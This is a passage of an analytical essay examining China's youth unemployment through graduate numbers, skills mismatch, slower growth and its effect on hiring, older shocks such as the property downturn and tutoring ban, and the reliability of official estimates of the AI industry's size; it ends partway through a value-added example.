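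Young people have higher unemployment than older people almost everywhere, because they have less experience and spend more time between education and work. In early 2026, the rate for under-25s was about 2.2 times the overall rate in the United States and 2.6 times in the European Union, based on figures in Caixin. In China it was three times the overall rate in February, and Fan puts the 2025 average at 3.2 times. The definitions treat students differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but China's gap looks wide.

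In December 2023 the youth rate was already almost four times the rate for people aged 30 to 59, so the use of AI in Chinese workplaces in 2025 and 2026 did not create the gap. A high youth rate beside a steady adult one suggests that young people have more difficulty getting a first job than keeping one, but it does not show why. The adult rate would stay the same whether employers had stopped recruiting juniors because of AI, had stopped because of poor sales, or were recruiting as many as before while more graduates applied.

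## Record graduate numbers and the jobs graduates look for

China had 12.7 million graduates in 2026, up from 12.22 million in 2025 and 10.76 million in 2022, according to figures on the careers site Academic Jobs. The number rose 18% in four years.

Nearly half of the 2025 graduates earned a vocational diploma, usually after three years of study, rather than a university degree. The Ministry of Education's bulletin *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026) divides the total into 5.73 million graduates of vocational colleges, 5.32 million with bachelor's degrees and 1.17 million postgraduates. Each year's total counts graduations, so someone who earns a diploma, then a bachelor's degree and then a master's is counted in three different years.

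The same bulletin allows a rough estimate of how many graduates look for work. In 2025 universities admitted 1.44 million postgraduates and moved about 900,000 vocational graduates on to bachelor's courses. Even if all of them came straight from the class of 2025, 9.9 million graduates, or about 81% of the class, did not go on to further study in China. The same share of the 2026 class would be about 10.3 million people.

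At that rate, the extra 480,000 graduates of 2026 added about 390,000 job seekers. The young urban labour force is probably about 30 million, so the youth unemployment rate would have risen by roughly one percentage point if none of them had found work, and by much less if they had found work at the same rate as their classmates. The August peak did not rise. One year's growth in the graduating class is too small to explain a rate of 18%, though two decades of growth may have had a larger effect by changing the kind of work young people look for.

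### Why the number keeps growing

The government began a large expansion of university places in 1999. Around that time China produced about one million graduates a year, or 6% of the age group, according to a commentary in Asia Times. By 2023 it produced 11.6 million, or 63%. These percentages imply about 17 million births behind the earlier class and 18 million behind the later one, so nearly all of the increase came from a larger share of young people going to college. (The 63% is somewhat too high, because it includes postgraduates who had already graduated once.)

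About 79.4 million people were aged 18 to 22 in 2025, an average of just under 16 million per year of age, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026). The class of 2026 was therefore larger than the class of 2023 even though it came from smaller birth cohorts. These figures do not support Academic Jobs' claim that a bulge in births in the early 2000s also raised graduate numbers.

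More students are now entering higher education than leaving it at every level, especially among postgraduates. The table is calculated from the ministry's bulletin. Its admissions column includes vocational graduates moving up to bachelor's courses and pupils entering vocational colleges from five-year programmes.

| Level | Graduated in 2025 (millions) | Admitted in 2025 (millions) | Difference |
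|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational college | 5.73 | 6.10 | +6% |
| Bachelor's | 5.32 | 6.09 | +15% |
| Postgraduate | 1.17 | 1.44 | +23% |
| Total | 12.22 | 13.63 | +12% |

Some of those admitted will drop out, so graduating classes at the end of the decade should be a little smaller than 13.6 million. Caixin Global's *Charts of the Day* (2026) gives a projection of 11.56 million graduates by 2029, excluding postgraduates, which suggests a total of about 13 million.

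Registrations for the gaokao, the national college entrance exam, fell from 13.42 million in 2024 to 12.9 million in 2026, but this is not yet the start of a long decline. The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, expects the number of students in higher education to peak in 2032, according to Asia News Network's *China’s primary school population peaks, middle school to follow* (2025). *我国省域学龄人口变化预测与高等教育布局结构优化研究* (Hu, Gong and Duan, 2026) projects that the college-age population will peak at 91.3 million in 2034 and then fall by about 31% by 2040, according to Caixin Global. Neither projection is for graduates, who leave college up to four years after they enter, but together they suggest that graduating classes will be largest in the mid-2030s.

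A later peak is possible if the share of young people going to college keeps rising. *2025—2035年我国高等教育规模与经费需求预测* (郭 and 刘, 2023) predicted that total enrolment would grow from 48.9 million in 2025 to 69 million in 2035, and its figure for 2025 was almost exactly right. *少子化趋势下2024-2050年高等教育生源供需预测与危机预警* (贺 and 郭, 2024) predicted that colleges would begin to run short of students around 2038. Under any of these forecasts, graduating classes will be large throughout the government's 2026 to 2030 employment plan.

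### How mismatch works

College expansion adds fewer people to the workforce than it adds graduates, because many graduates would otherwise have started work at 18. It mainly changes when they start and what jobs they hope to get. Someone who might once have gone from school to an assembly line now enters the job market three or four years later with a diploma, often paid for by parents who hoped it would lead to an office job. College expansion can therefore create a shortage of factory applicants as well as a surplus of office applicants.

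Suppose 100 graduates are looking for work and employers have 100 vacancies, 50 in offices, technology firms and government and 50 in factories and care services. If 70 graduates apply only for the first kind of job and 30 for the second, employers fill 80 vacancies, leaving 20 graduates unemployed and 20 factory and care jobs empty. Economists call this mismatch. It can arise because graduates do not want the vacant jobs, lack the skills for them, or live in a different city.

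Graduates' skills adjust slowly to the job market because students choose a subject years before they look for work. MyCOS, a private education consultancy in Beijing that surveys graduates, publishes a yearly "green list" of subjects with good and growing job prospects. All six on the 2026 list are branches of engineering, including microelectronics, automation and vehicle engineering, according to Caixin Global's *China’s College Graduates Follow Industry to Smaller Cities, Report Says* (2026). Microelectronics was on the list for the fifth year in a row. Network engineering has dropped off it, so a student who chose that subject in 2022 because the internet industry was hiring would have graduated into a different job market.

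MyCOS also found that 71% of bachelor's graduates in the class of 2025 worked in a field related to their degree, compared with 59% of vocational graduates. The lower vocational figure is surprising because vocational colleges are meant to train people for particular jobs. It suggests that the mismatch between study and work extends beyond arts graduates waiting for office jobs.

Teaching may be the next field where graduates struggle to find work. Education was the largest employer of that year's bachelor's graduates, taking 14.2%, ahead of information technology services (9.3%) and electronics manufacturing (7.0%). But primary school enrolment peaked in 2023, and Huai expected middle schools to follow in 2026 and high schools in 2029. With fewer pupils, schools will eventually need fewer teachers, just as the largest graduating classes enter the job market.

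#### Competition for government jobs

The national civil service exam shows how much graduates want secure work. Registration for the 2027 intake closed on 24 October 2026, the day after the State Council published the guidelines. About 3.45 million applicants passed the eligibility check for 35,700 posts, or about 97 per post (Sun, 2026, *China's 'strictest-ever' 2027 civil service exam draws 3.45 million*). The 2019 exam had 1.38 million such applicants.

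The number of eligible applicants fell by 268,000 from the year before, after rising for seven years in a row. But the government also cut about 2,400 posts, and competition among those who sat the exam rose slightly, from 74 candidates per post to 76 (Zou, 2025, *Millions vie for civil service jobs*; 熊, 2026, *2027年度“国考”开考 270.4万人参加考试*). Most people aged 18 to 38 can apply, so not all of the candidates were new graduates. But the government aimed 24,600 of the posts at new graduates, which gives them a reason to try for one before settling for something else.

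Competition varies widely even within the civil service. More than 6,000 people applied for a single border police post in Jilin province, while 83 posts had no applicants when registration closed, according to Global Times' *China's national civil service exam registration closes* (2026). The posts without applicants were mainly in maritime safety, railway policing and border inspection. Restrictions on who may apply probably explain some of the difference.

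#### What the pay figures suggest

Pay is rising for some jobs, as it should be if factories and care services are short of workers. *China's Blue-Collar Wage Growth Beats White-Collar Pay for Sixth Year* (Guo, 2026) describes a think-tank survey in which food delivery riders earned an average of 8,325 yuan a month in 2025 and maternity caregivers 10,128 yuan. Riders' incomes had grown by more than 10% a year since 2023. MyCOS put average pay for the class of 2025 at 6,435 yuan for bachelor's graduates and 4,882 yuan for vocational graduates.

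Delivery riders appear to earn more per month than graduates starting office jobs, but the comparison is less clear once hours are included. Riders earned 37.3 yuan an hour, so their monthly figure implies about 223 hours of work, or more than 50 a week. A bachelor's graduate who earns 6,435 yuan a month and works 40 hours a week makes almost the same hourly rate, though many graduates work longer and so earn less per hour. The rider average also includes people with years of experience, whereas the graduates had only just started.

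The office job may still be the better choice, because pay usually rises with experience and the contract includes a pension. Only 54.8% of the flexible workers in the think tank's survey believed they had real opportunities for advancement. Turning down delivery work can therefore make sense over a 30-year career, even if it means a few months without pay.

There is less sign of a general shortage of factory workers. *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* reported that the employment index in China's official survey of manufacturing purchasing managers had been contracting since March 2023. Some factories may be unable to find automation engineers, but manufacturing as a whole has been cutting staff rather than offering plentiful jobs for school leavers to turn down.

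### What graduates do instead of taking a standard job

**Further study.** In the class of 2025, 30.0% of bachelor's graduates in agriculture, 29.4% in science and 21.7% in engineering went on to postgraduate study, but only 9.9% in education did, according to MyCOS figures in China News Service's *研究报告：读研向基础学科、前沿领域集中* (2026). Applications for the postgraduate entrance exam peaked at 4.74 million in 2023 and then fell for three years, according to a report by the tutoring company New Oriental, covered by 环球网. New Oriental sells exam courses and has an interest in how people read the trend, but its figures fit the MyCOS surveys.

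MyCOS found that 3.4% of bachelor's graduates in the class of 2025 were out of work and preparing for the postgraduate exam, down from 5.6% in the class of 2023. This fall of 2.2 percentage points, or about 115,000 people, may have raised the official youth unemployment rate slightly, because people studying only for that exam are outside the labour force. If all 115,000 had instead looked for work or prepared for the civil service exam, and none had found a job, the youth rate would have risen by about 0.3 points with no change in the number of jobs.

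Flexible employment means work without a standard full-time contract, including platform, part-time and self-employed work. It accounted for 6.9% of bachelor's graduates in the class of 2025, up from 4.2% in the class of 2021, according to MyCOS figures in Jennings's *More Chinese graduates explore gig work as pay growth trails national averages*. The increase among vocational graduates was slightly larger. MyCOS counts both company founders and parcel couriers in this category, so the total does not show how many graduates had wanted a standard job.

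Estimates of flexible employment across the whole workforce vary widely. The think tank behind the pay figures, founded by a Beijing university and an employment association, estimated 280 million flexible workers in 2025 and expected 320 million in 2026. Caixin's coverage, including *灵活就业规模继续扩大* (2026), has used a figure of more than 200 million. The gap is too large to be growth alone and probably comes from different definitions. The think tank also said 320 million was more than 40% of urban employment, but it would be closer to two-thirds of an urban labour force of about 500 million. Its total may include rural workers. Most flexible workers are not recent graduates, so the MyCOS percentages are a better guide to what graduates do.

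**Smaller cities and home towns.** Among the class of 2025, 63% went to work in prefecture-level cities or smaller places, compared with 58% of the class of 2021. MyCOS links the increase to industry moving to smaller cities. The figure includes both people who returned home and people who followed a job somewhere new. Tang (2026), in *In Depth*, describes one graduate who went home, Chen Huan. Chen had a master's degree in social work from a leading law school and became a community worker in her home town in Jiangsu for 4,000 yuan a month, less than the average vocational graduate earns. She meant the job to be temporary, but then failed the civil service exams and found that she had few transferable skills.

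The share of bachelor's graduates still looking for work rose from 5.2% in the class of 2020 to 7.9% in the class of 2024, according to MyCOS figures in Caixin Global's *Gen Z Faces Toughest Job Market as Entry-Level Roles Vanish* (2025). In September 2026, Caixin again reported a rising share of graduates awaiting employment, in *又一年青年失业率高企，待业者如何抉择？*. These percentages are much lower than the youth unemployment rate partly because they are shares of all graduates, including those in further study. The youth rate also covers people who left school without a degree. Surveys like MyCOS's may also undercount graduates without a job, if they are less willing to answer.

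### Skills and expectations, or too few good jobs?

The State Council's employment-first plan treats mismatch as the main problem and proposes to make graduates' employment record an important factor in deciding how many students each course may admit. It treats young people's preferences as part of the problem, and aims to guide them towards a "correct" view of careers with slogans to the effect that no occupation is nobler than another and that grassroots work can be just as brilliant. The plan also tells officials to change employers' attitudes to hiring and encourages firms to train their new recruits.

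Critics think young people are mostly responding sensibly to a shortage of good jobs. Xing, the ANZ economist, spoke of an "oversupply" of labour, caused partly by weak domestic demand. Caixin Global's commentary *China's Civil Service Exam Is the New Gaokao* (2025) argues that university expansion has reduced the value of a degree so far that the civil service exam has become the main route to a better life. On this view, a campaign to change attitudes would not increase the number of secure, decently paid jobs.

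Graduates were willing to accept low pay and dull work if the job was stable. This does not fit the simplest version of the official argument, that they are too proud for modest work. Community jobs pay as little as 4,000 yuan a month in some provinces and involve handling residents' complaints and occasional night duty, yet graduates compete fiercely for them. One district of Hefei had 11,808 applicants for 96 posts, or 123 for each, Tang reported. Local governments cut their recruitment of community workers from about 118,000 in 2020 to 68,000 in 2025, according to the exam-training company Offcn.

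Graduates have also changed their behaviour in the ways officials recommend. More of them now work in smaller cities, in manufacturing and in flexible jobs than five years ago, and fewer are putting off work to resit the postgraduate exam. The share still looking for work rose even as expectations came down, which suggests that unrealistic expectations are not the main cause.

But pay data weaken the critics' case too. Starting pay for bachelor's graduates rose by 7.7% over five years after inflation, according to MyCOS, and it would probably have fallen if jobs had become scarce in every field. The average makes the market look better than it was because it covers only graduates who found work, but it is still hard to reconcile with a general collapse in demand for graduates. The same engineering subjects also appear repeatedly on the green list, which suggests that some employers cannot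 find the people they want, so the official account is better supported on skills than on attitudes.

Better data on vacancies would help to settle the dispute. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 graduates stayed unemployed while 20 jobs stayed empty. If employers had offered only 80 jobs and filled them all, the same 20 graduates would have been unemployed, but no jobs would have been empty. The unemployment rate is the same in both cases. A count of jobs still unfilled after, say, three months could show which case applies, especially if it included each job's occupation, city and pay.

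Current vacancy figures are not a reliable measure of how many jobs are open to graduates. *China to have 12.7 million new college graduates next year* (Zou, 2025) reports that university recruitment events in the autumn of 2025 offered more than 12 million openings, almost one for every 2026 graduate. But a firm can advertise the same post at several universities, and the total does not show how many posts were filled. Applications per post are no more reliable. Nine in ten graduates now use AI to help them apply for jobs, according to a survey by the recruitment company 51job, reported in 上观新闻's *2026校园招聘白皮书发布* (2026). If AI makes it easier to send many applications, competition will look fiercer even where the number of jobs has not changed.

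*AI 时代的中国劳动力市场*, by researchers at ShanghaiTech University, uses a more promising source. It sorts 743 million job advertisements from the main recruitment platforms, covering 2022 to April 2026, into 1,267 occupations. Advertisements don't show who was hired, but matching them with graduates' subjects and employment records could show whether unemployment is concentrated among people whose degrees are in low demand. If microelectronics graduates find work within weeks while history graduates wait a year, changing the courses should help. If both groups have been waiting longer since 2022, changing the courses would mostly change which graduates are unemployed.

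Researchers could also ask unemployed graduates which offers they have turned down and what those jobs paid. Someone who has refused three factory jobs is in a different position from someone who has sent 200 applications and received no offer, but the NBS survey counts both as unemployed.

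## Slower growth and why it falls on new entrants

If graduates are unemployed because there are too few jobs, slower growth is an obvious possible cause. China's economy grew by 5.0%, 4.3% and 4.5% year on year in the first, second and third quarters of 2026, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). Growth in the same quarters of 2025 was 5.4%, 5.2% and 4.8%, according to the NBS's *National Economy Witnessed Steady Progress with Positive Results Achieved in High-Quality Development* (2025). AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* reports that the government's target of 4.5% to 5% is its lowest in decades.

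Growth had slowed over the year but picked up slightly just before the guidelines came out. The NBS published the third-quarter figure on 19 October, three days after the date on the guidelines. When the State Council finished the text, the latest published figure was therefore still the second quarter's 4.3%, which was below the target range.

Consumer spending contributed little to the pickup. Yicai Global's *China’s GDP Growth Rebounds to 4.5% in Third Quarter* (2026) cited milder weather and faster policy support, and the brokerage Huatai Securities cited exports and the comparison with a weak third quarter in 2025. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Improving demand fuels Q3 growth* (2026) included an analyst who credited mainly industrial production. Mao Shengyong, the deputy head of the NBS, still called insufficient domestic demand a significant challenge.

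### Weak spending at home, strong sales abroad

The total combines very different trends. The table shows year-on-year changes. The October figures (彭, 2026, *中国发布丨10月国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优*) came out on 16 November, after the guidelines.

| Indicator | January to September 2026 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-asset investment | −7.2% | −8.1% |
| Property development investment | −20.6% | −21.6% |
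| Private investment | −10.4% | −11.4% |
| Manufacturing investment | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| Retail sales of consumer goods | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Retail sales of services | +5.0% | +4.9% |
| Goods exports, in yuan | +16.4% | +17.6% |
| High-tech manufacturing output | +14.3% | +17.6% (October only) |

Fixed-asset investment, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machinery and infrastructure, had already fallen by 3.8% in 2025, according to the NBS's *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2025*. The NBS's *Investment in Fixed Assets from January to April 2026* shows a fall of only 1.6% in the first four months of 2026. For the January to September total to be down 7.2%, investment from May to September must have been roughly 11% lower than a year earlier. The fall in property investment also deepened, from 11.2% in the first quarter, according to the NBS's *Investment in Real Estate Development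 from January to March 2026*.

GDP can grow while this measure falls, partly because the measure includes purchases of land and existing buildings, which add nothing to output. The fall still means less work for builders, architects, suppliers and the banks that lend to them.

Retail sales grew hardly faster than consumer prices (0.9%), so shops and restaurants probably sold little more than the year before. Exports grew much faster, but imports rose by 22.3%. China exported about 3.3 trillion yuan more in goods than in the same months of 2025 and imported about 3.1 trillion yuan more. Some of the extra imports were probably parts for the exported goods, and workers in other countries made those parts.

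Investment fell in 2025, and that November Fu, the NBS spokesman, said lower profitability and cautious private investors had slowed it, according to the South China Morning Post. Weak profits are a poorer explanation for 2026, because larger industrial firms made 15.7% more profit in the first eight months than a year earlier, yet private investment fell faster than it had in 2025. Higher prices for energy and AI-related goods may have concentrated the gains in a few industries. Private firms may also doubt that enough customers in China would buy what a new factory or shop would sell.

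Some kinds of investment were still growing. Spending on equipment rose 9.7% in the first nine months, and investment in internet and related services rose 46.7%, according to the *Economic Daily*'s *投资结构持续向新向优* (2026). New machines can create jobs for engineers, but a data centre needs few staff once it is running.

### Which kinds of growth create graduate jobs?

Growth led by exports and advanced manufacturing may create fewer graduate jobs than growth led by services, property and private firms. A modern battery plant can greatly increase its output with few extra workers, and many of those it hires are technicians or specialised engineers. A property boom creates work for sales staff, designers, lawyers and loan officers with a wide range of degrees. The land sales also help local governments pay for the community and civil service jobs that graduates compete for.

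The national accounts only partly fit this argument, because services grew faster than the rest of the economy in the first nine months of 2026. They grew by 5.2%, while the secondary sector (industry and construction) grew by 3.8%. Services contributed about two-thirds of total growth when each sector's growth is weighted by its share of GDP. Information technology services grew by 10.4% and leasing and business services by 12.3%. Both employ many graduates, although the second category also includes security guards and agency workers.

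Exports therefore led growth only in the sense that foreign demand was much stronger than domestic demand. Chinese officials prefer to talk of "new growth drivers", which include advanced manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services. These drivers contributed more than 40% of growth in the first nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). That share is a poor guide to hiring because the category includes both factories and software firms.

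Employment data are a better test, but the most complete source, the national economic census, is held only every five years, and the latest covers the end of 2023. The table includes people working for companies, public bodies and other organisations, but excludes another 180 million in small self-employed businesses.

| Sector | Employed at end of 2023 (millions) | Change since end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
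| Industry (mining, manufacturing and utilities) | 114.3 | −0.8% |
| Construction (calculated) | about 50 | about −13% |
| Property developers | 2.7 | −27% |
| Finance | 12.4 | −32% |
| Wholesale and retail | 53.3 | +32.9% |
| Research and technical services | 17.0 | +43.7% |
| All industry, construction and services | 429.0 | +11.9% |

The NBS's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census* (2024) gives the figures for industry (No. 3), wholesale and retail (No. 4), and research (No. 5). The US broadcaster VOA reported the losses in finance and property, and Belt and Road Portal's *China Focus* gives the total. The construction estimate is the 164 million secondary-sector workers reported in Cheng's *Spike in tertiary sector workforce boosting GDP* (2024) minus those in industry.

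The census supports the first half of the argument. Industry employed slightly fewer people in 2023 than in 2018, even though it produced more, while services added about 54 million jobs over the same period. Manufacturing jobs also shifted from textiles and clothing towards more technical industries, according to Longport's *A Corner of Transformation*, a summary on an investment site. That shift probably helped engineering graduates more than others.

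But the contrast between sectors is somewhat exaggerated. Wang Guanhua, an NBS official, said that some design and quality inspection work had moved out of manufacturing. If a factory outsources an inspector's job, the census may show one fewer industrial job and one more service job, even though the inspector is doing the same work.

The census does not suggest that service jobs in general had become scarce. The shrinking size of employers may matter more for graduates. The number of organisations in industry, construction and services rose by 52.7% in the five years, much faster than the number of people working in them, so the average organisation shrank from about 18 people to 13. Better coverage of tiny firms could account for part of the change. A firm of 13 is unlikely to recruit at universities every autumn or run a training scheme, and it may need someone who can do the job on the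 first day.

Private industrial firms increased output by 4.3% in the first nine months, compared with 5.3% for all larger industrial firms, and private investment was falling. But foreign trade by private firms rose by 19.1%, so private business was not doing badly everywhere. These figures do not measure hiring in 2026.

### Why a slowdown reaches young people first

Most workers already have a job and need only keep it, whereas a new entrant needs a vacancy. The number of vacancies falls much faster than the number of jobs when a firm stops growing. The number of people a firm hires in a year follows from a simple sum:

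hires = people who leave + change in headcount

Suppose 80 people leave a firm of 1,000 employees each year to retire, move or change jobs. To grow by 20, the firm must hire 100 people. It can shrink by 20 without dismissing anyone if it hires 60. Hiring is 40% lower in the second case, although headcount changes by only 2% in either direction.

A firm may decide to shrink its workforce even while its sales are rising. If each employee produces 4% more every year, through better equipment and experience, sales must grow by about 4% a year for the firm to need the same number of people.

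| Growth in sales | People who leave | Headcount after a year | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 80 | 1,020 | 100 |
| 4% | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 2% | 80 | 980 | 60 |
| 2% | 60 | 980 | 40 |

In bad years, employees often stay where they are because they see few openings elsewhere, so the firm has fewer people to replace. In the last row, only 60 leave and hiring falls to 40, which is 60% below the good year.

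Hiring of new entrants can fall more sharply than total hiring. Suppose 40 of the 100 people hired in the good year came straight from education. In the bad year, the firm may fill 45 of its 60 vacancies with experienced people who have lost jobs elsewhere. It then hires only 15 new entrants, a fall of more than 60%, without dismissing any existing employee.

Chinese firms have a financial reason to adjust in this way. An employer generally owes redundant staff a month's pay for every year of service, while cancelling a recruitment round costs almost nothing. Firms can also use overtime to meet new orders before they recruit. Employees at Chinese companies already averaged 48.3 hours a week in September 2026, and at 40 hours a week the same total hours would take about a fifth more people.

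Slower growth doesn't always fall on new entrants. Some firms cut costs by replacing senior staff with cheaper juniors, which would raise unemployment among older workers and help new entrants. The steady unemployment rate for people aged 30 to 59 suggests that this was not the main pattern in 2026.

GDP growth in the first three quarters was about half a percentage point lower in 2026 than in 2025. By the same calculation, a slowdown of that size would reduce the invented firm's hires from 100 to about 95. This is consistent with the slight rise in youth unemployment, but the change in GDP growth is a weak explanation for a rate near 18%. A slowdown concentrated in a few industries can reduce hiring more than the average implies, because a property agency with collapsing sales may stop hiring altogether while a battery maker expands without adding staff.

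AI would affect this calculation by making output per employee grow faster. If output per employee rose by 6% a year instead of 4%, a firm with 4% sales growth would hire about 60 people instead of 80, the same number as if its sales growth had halved. Hiring totals alone therefore cannot show whether AI or slower sales growth caused a fall in hiring.

### Property, tutoring and internet platforms

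Three kinds of employer that had recruited many graduates ran into trouble from 2020. The government limited borrowing by property developers that year, and several large ones defaulted the following year. In July 2021 the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects. Regulators also fined internet platforms for antitrust violations in 2021, investigated their handling of data and limited how long children could play online games.

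Job losses are best documented in property. Developers employed about 1 million fewer people in 2023 than in 2018. Construction lost about 7 million workers over the same period, although most building jobs never went to graduates. In the third quarter of 2023, construction employment was still about 3% lower than a year earlier, according to the data company Macrobond (2023). Property investment was down by another fifth in 2026, so the losses have very likely continued since the 2023 census.

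The fall in finance was larger, at almost 6 million people, but the property downturn probably caused only part of it. Insurers had relied on huge numbers of agents paid by commission and were cutting their number in these years. Many of those agents were not recent graduates, and some had barely earned a living from the work.

There is no reliable national count of jobs lost in tutoring. The NBS's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* puts employment in education at 26.8 million in 2023 but combines tutors with schoolteachers and university staff. Even separate figures for 2018 and 2023 would miss many of the lost jobs, because tutoring companies expanded quickly in 2019 and 2020, before the ban. The best-known company figure comes from New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, who announced in January 2022 that the company had dismissed 60,000 people the previous year.

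This loss probably mattered more to graduates than its size suggests. Tutoring companies recruited people in their twenties with degrees in languages, history or mathematics and required little experience. Some former tutors moved into schools or taught art and sport, which the ban did not cover, but schools generally require a teaching certificate and recruit more slowly.

Platform companies also shrank, though this is harder to attribute to the restrictions. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, employed about 255,000 people in March 2022 and about 205,000 two years later, according to its annual reports. Competition from newer rivals and weak consumer spending contributed, and the count includes shop staff as well as programmers. Information technology services grew by 11.1% in 2025, according to the NBS's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*, so the digital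 economy as a whole did not stagnate.

The people dismissed in 2021 are mostly too old to be counted in today's youth unemployment rate. Someone who was tutoring at 23 that year is now about 28. A person who is 22 in 2026 was still at school when the ban came in. The ban affects the younger person through the yearly recruitment that no longer happens.

As a rough estimate, if 8% of staff left each year, as in the invented firm, the million jobs that developers cut would have produced about 80,000 openings annually. That is enough for less than 1% of the roughly 10 million graduates who look for work. Adding the lost jobs in finance brings the total to about 550,000 openings, or around 5%, though turnover among insurance agents is surely higher than 8%. Other service industries added more jobs than developers and finance lost, but those jobs may not have offered the same pay, training or chance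 to start an office career with an ordinary degree.

### How much of the problem is older than generative AI?

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. It became widely known after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese regulators cleared the first domestic chatbots for general public use at the end of August 2023. Youth unemployment was high before either date. Under the old definition, which included students, the NBS reported a rate of 16.2% for July 2021 and 19.9% for July 2022. ChatGPT cannot have contributed to that rise. The tutoring ban, the property downturn and the restrictions on platforms may all have contributed. Pandemic lockdowns, including two months in Shanghai in the spring of 2022, also contributed, and the national figures do not separate the effects of these causes.

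The current youth unemployment series uses one definition throughout, so the same month can be compared across years. It starts at 14.9% in December 2023, when AI tools had been on general release for four months and few Chinese firms can have reorganised their work around them. The December 2025 rate was between 16.3% and 16.9%, so the rate was already about nine-tenths as high two years earlier.

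That share measures the level of unemployment but does not identify its causes. The lockdowns ended in December 2022, and if they had been keeping the rate high, it should have fallen afterwards. If some of the older pressures eased while firms began using AI for junior work, the rate could have stayed almost the same even though its causes had changed. Property, the largest of the older pressures, had not eased by 2026, so the causes are unlikely to have changed completely.

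Comparing regions could help separate the effects of weak demand and AI. Investment in the first nine months fell by 26.0% in the north-east and by 8.7% in the west, according to 财经网's *1-9月全国固定资产投资同比下降7.2%* (2026). If weak demand is the main cause, youth unemployment should have risen most where investment and property sales fell furthest, including in places where few firms use AI. If it rose most in cities with many software and media companies and steady local demand, AI would be a more likely cause. A fair comparison would also have to track graduates who leave weak regions to look for work elsewhere.

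## The size of the AI industry and AI use in factories

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for promoting the AI industry, put the core industry (the firms that make AI products and services) at 1.2 trillion yuan and the adoption rate among larger manufacturers at 30%. These figures are of little help in comparing cities by their use of AI, which requires good data on which firms use it and how much.

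### Where the 1.2 trillion yuan comes from

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the MIIT, estimates the industry's size. In January 2026 its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) put the industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24% from 2023, and said it was expected to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Officials made the estimate sound more certain as they repeated it.

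| Date | Who gave the figure | How firm it was | AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | CAICT | Expected | – |
| 21 January 2026 | Zhang Yunming, vice minister | Expected, according to "relevant institutions" | Over 6,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Li Lecheng, minister | Stated as fact | Over 6,200 |
| August 2026 | CAICT | Estimated, up 40% | Over 6,600 |
| 2 December 2026 | Wei Wei, MIIT department head | Stated as fact | Over 6,600 |

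The rows come, in order, from Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025); *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (China Electronics News, 2026); the China Electronics News (2026) report on the minister's remarks; Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026); and Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The "official figures" that Xinhua cited in October therefore come from an estimate that CAICT published before the end of 2025.

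Growth from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan would be 33%, not 40%. Both totals are minimums, so growth could still have been 40%, but other official figures are harder to reconcile. CCID (2026), in *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁*, cites the MIIT for a total of over 900 billion yuan as of September 2025, the same figure CAICT gives for 2024. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025), the capital's core AI industry was worth nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half of the national total, which implies about 700 billion yuan nationwide.

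The main difficulty in measuring the AI industry's size is probably defining the industry. CAICT divides it into applications (55% of the total), foundations such as chips, computing power and data (38%), and models and the software frameworks for building them (7%). Models and frameworks grew fastest in 2025, by 189%, but they account for only about 84 billion yuan. Applications are products that use AI, and it is unclear which products belong in that category. A car with driver assistance, for example, could count in full, in part or not at all. In 2026, CAICT was still drafting two standards, one on the boundary of the industry and one on which companies count as AI companies.

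Local governments seem to define the AI industry more broadly. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan. China Speech Valley, a cluster in Hefei, had 2,400 firms with revenue of 240 billion yuan at the end of 2025, according to China Information News's *智赋制造 提质升级* (2026). Together with Beijing's 2024 figure, these come to 1.14 trillion yuan, or 95% of the national total. That leaves 5% for the rest of the country, including Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong, which CAICT lists among the five leading regions. Hefei's province, Anhui, is not on that list.

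Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, show how a statistical agency might count the industry instead. (Geng works at the research institute of the NBS.) They include every firm in certain industries, such as chip design and industrial robots. They then search other firms' business descriptions for 110 keywords and ask government departments to confirm the matches. The keywords include "database", "blockchain" and "smart home", so the count depends heavily on how strictly officials check the matches. In a trial in one region, revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024 and profit fell by 2.1%. CAICT's national growth rate for that year was twice as high, though one region may not be typical.

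### Why the figure is not a share of GDP

CAICT calls the 1.2 trillion yuan the industry's "scale" without saying whether it means revenue or value added. English reports vary, and CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) calls it "output value". It is most likely revenue or something close to it, because Zhu and colleagues measure the industry by operating revenue, and Li explicitly labelled a different figure he gave on the same occasion (41.7 trillion yuan) as industrial value added.

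The core AI industry's reported size is equivalent to about 0.9% of China's 2025 GDP, which was about 140 trillion yuan. But GDP is the sum of value added, which is each firm's sales minus the inputs it buys from other firms. Suppose a chip designer sells chips to a camera maker for 30 million yuan. The camera maker sells smart cameras to an installer for 70 million, and the installer sells a finished inspection system to a factory for 100 million.

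| Firm | Revenue (million yuan) | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Camera maker | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Installer | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

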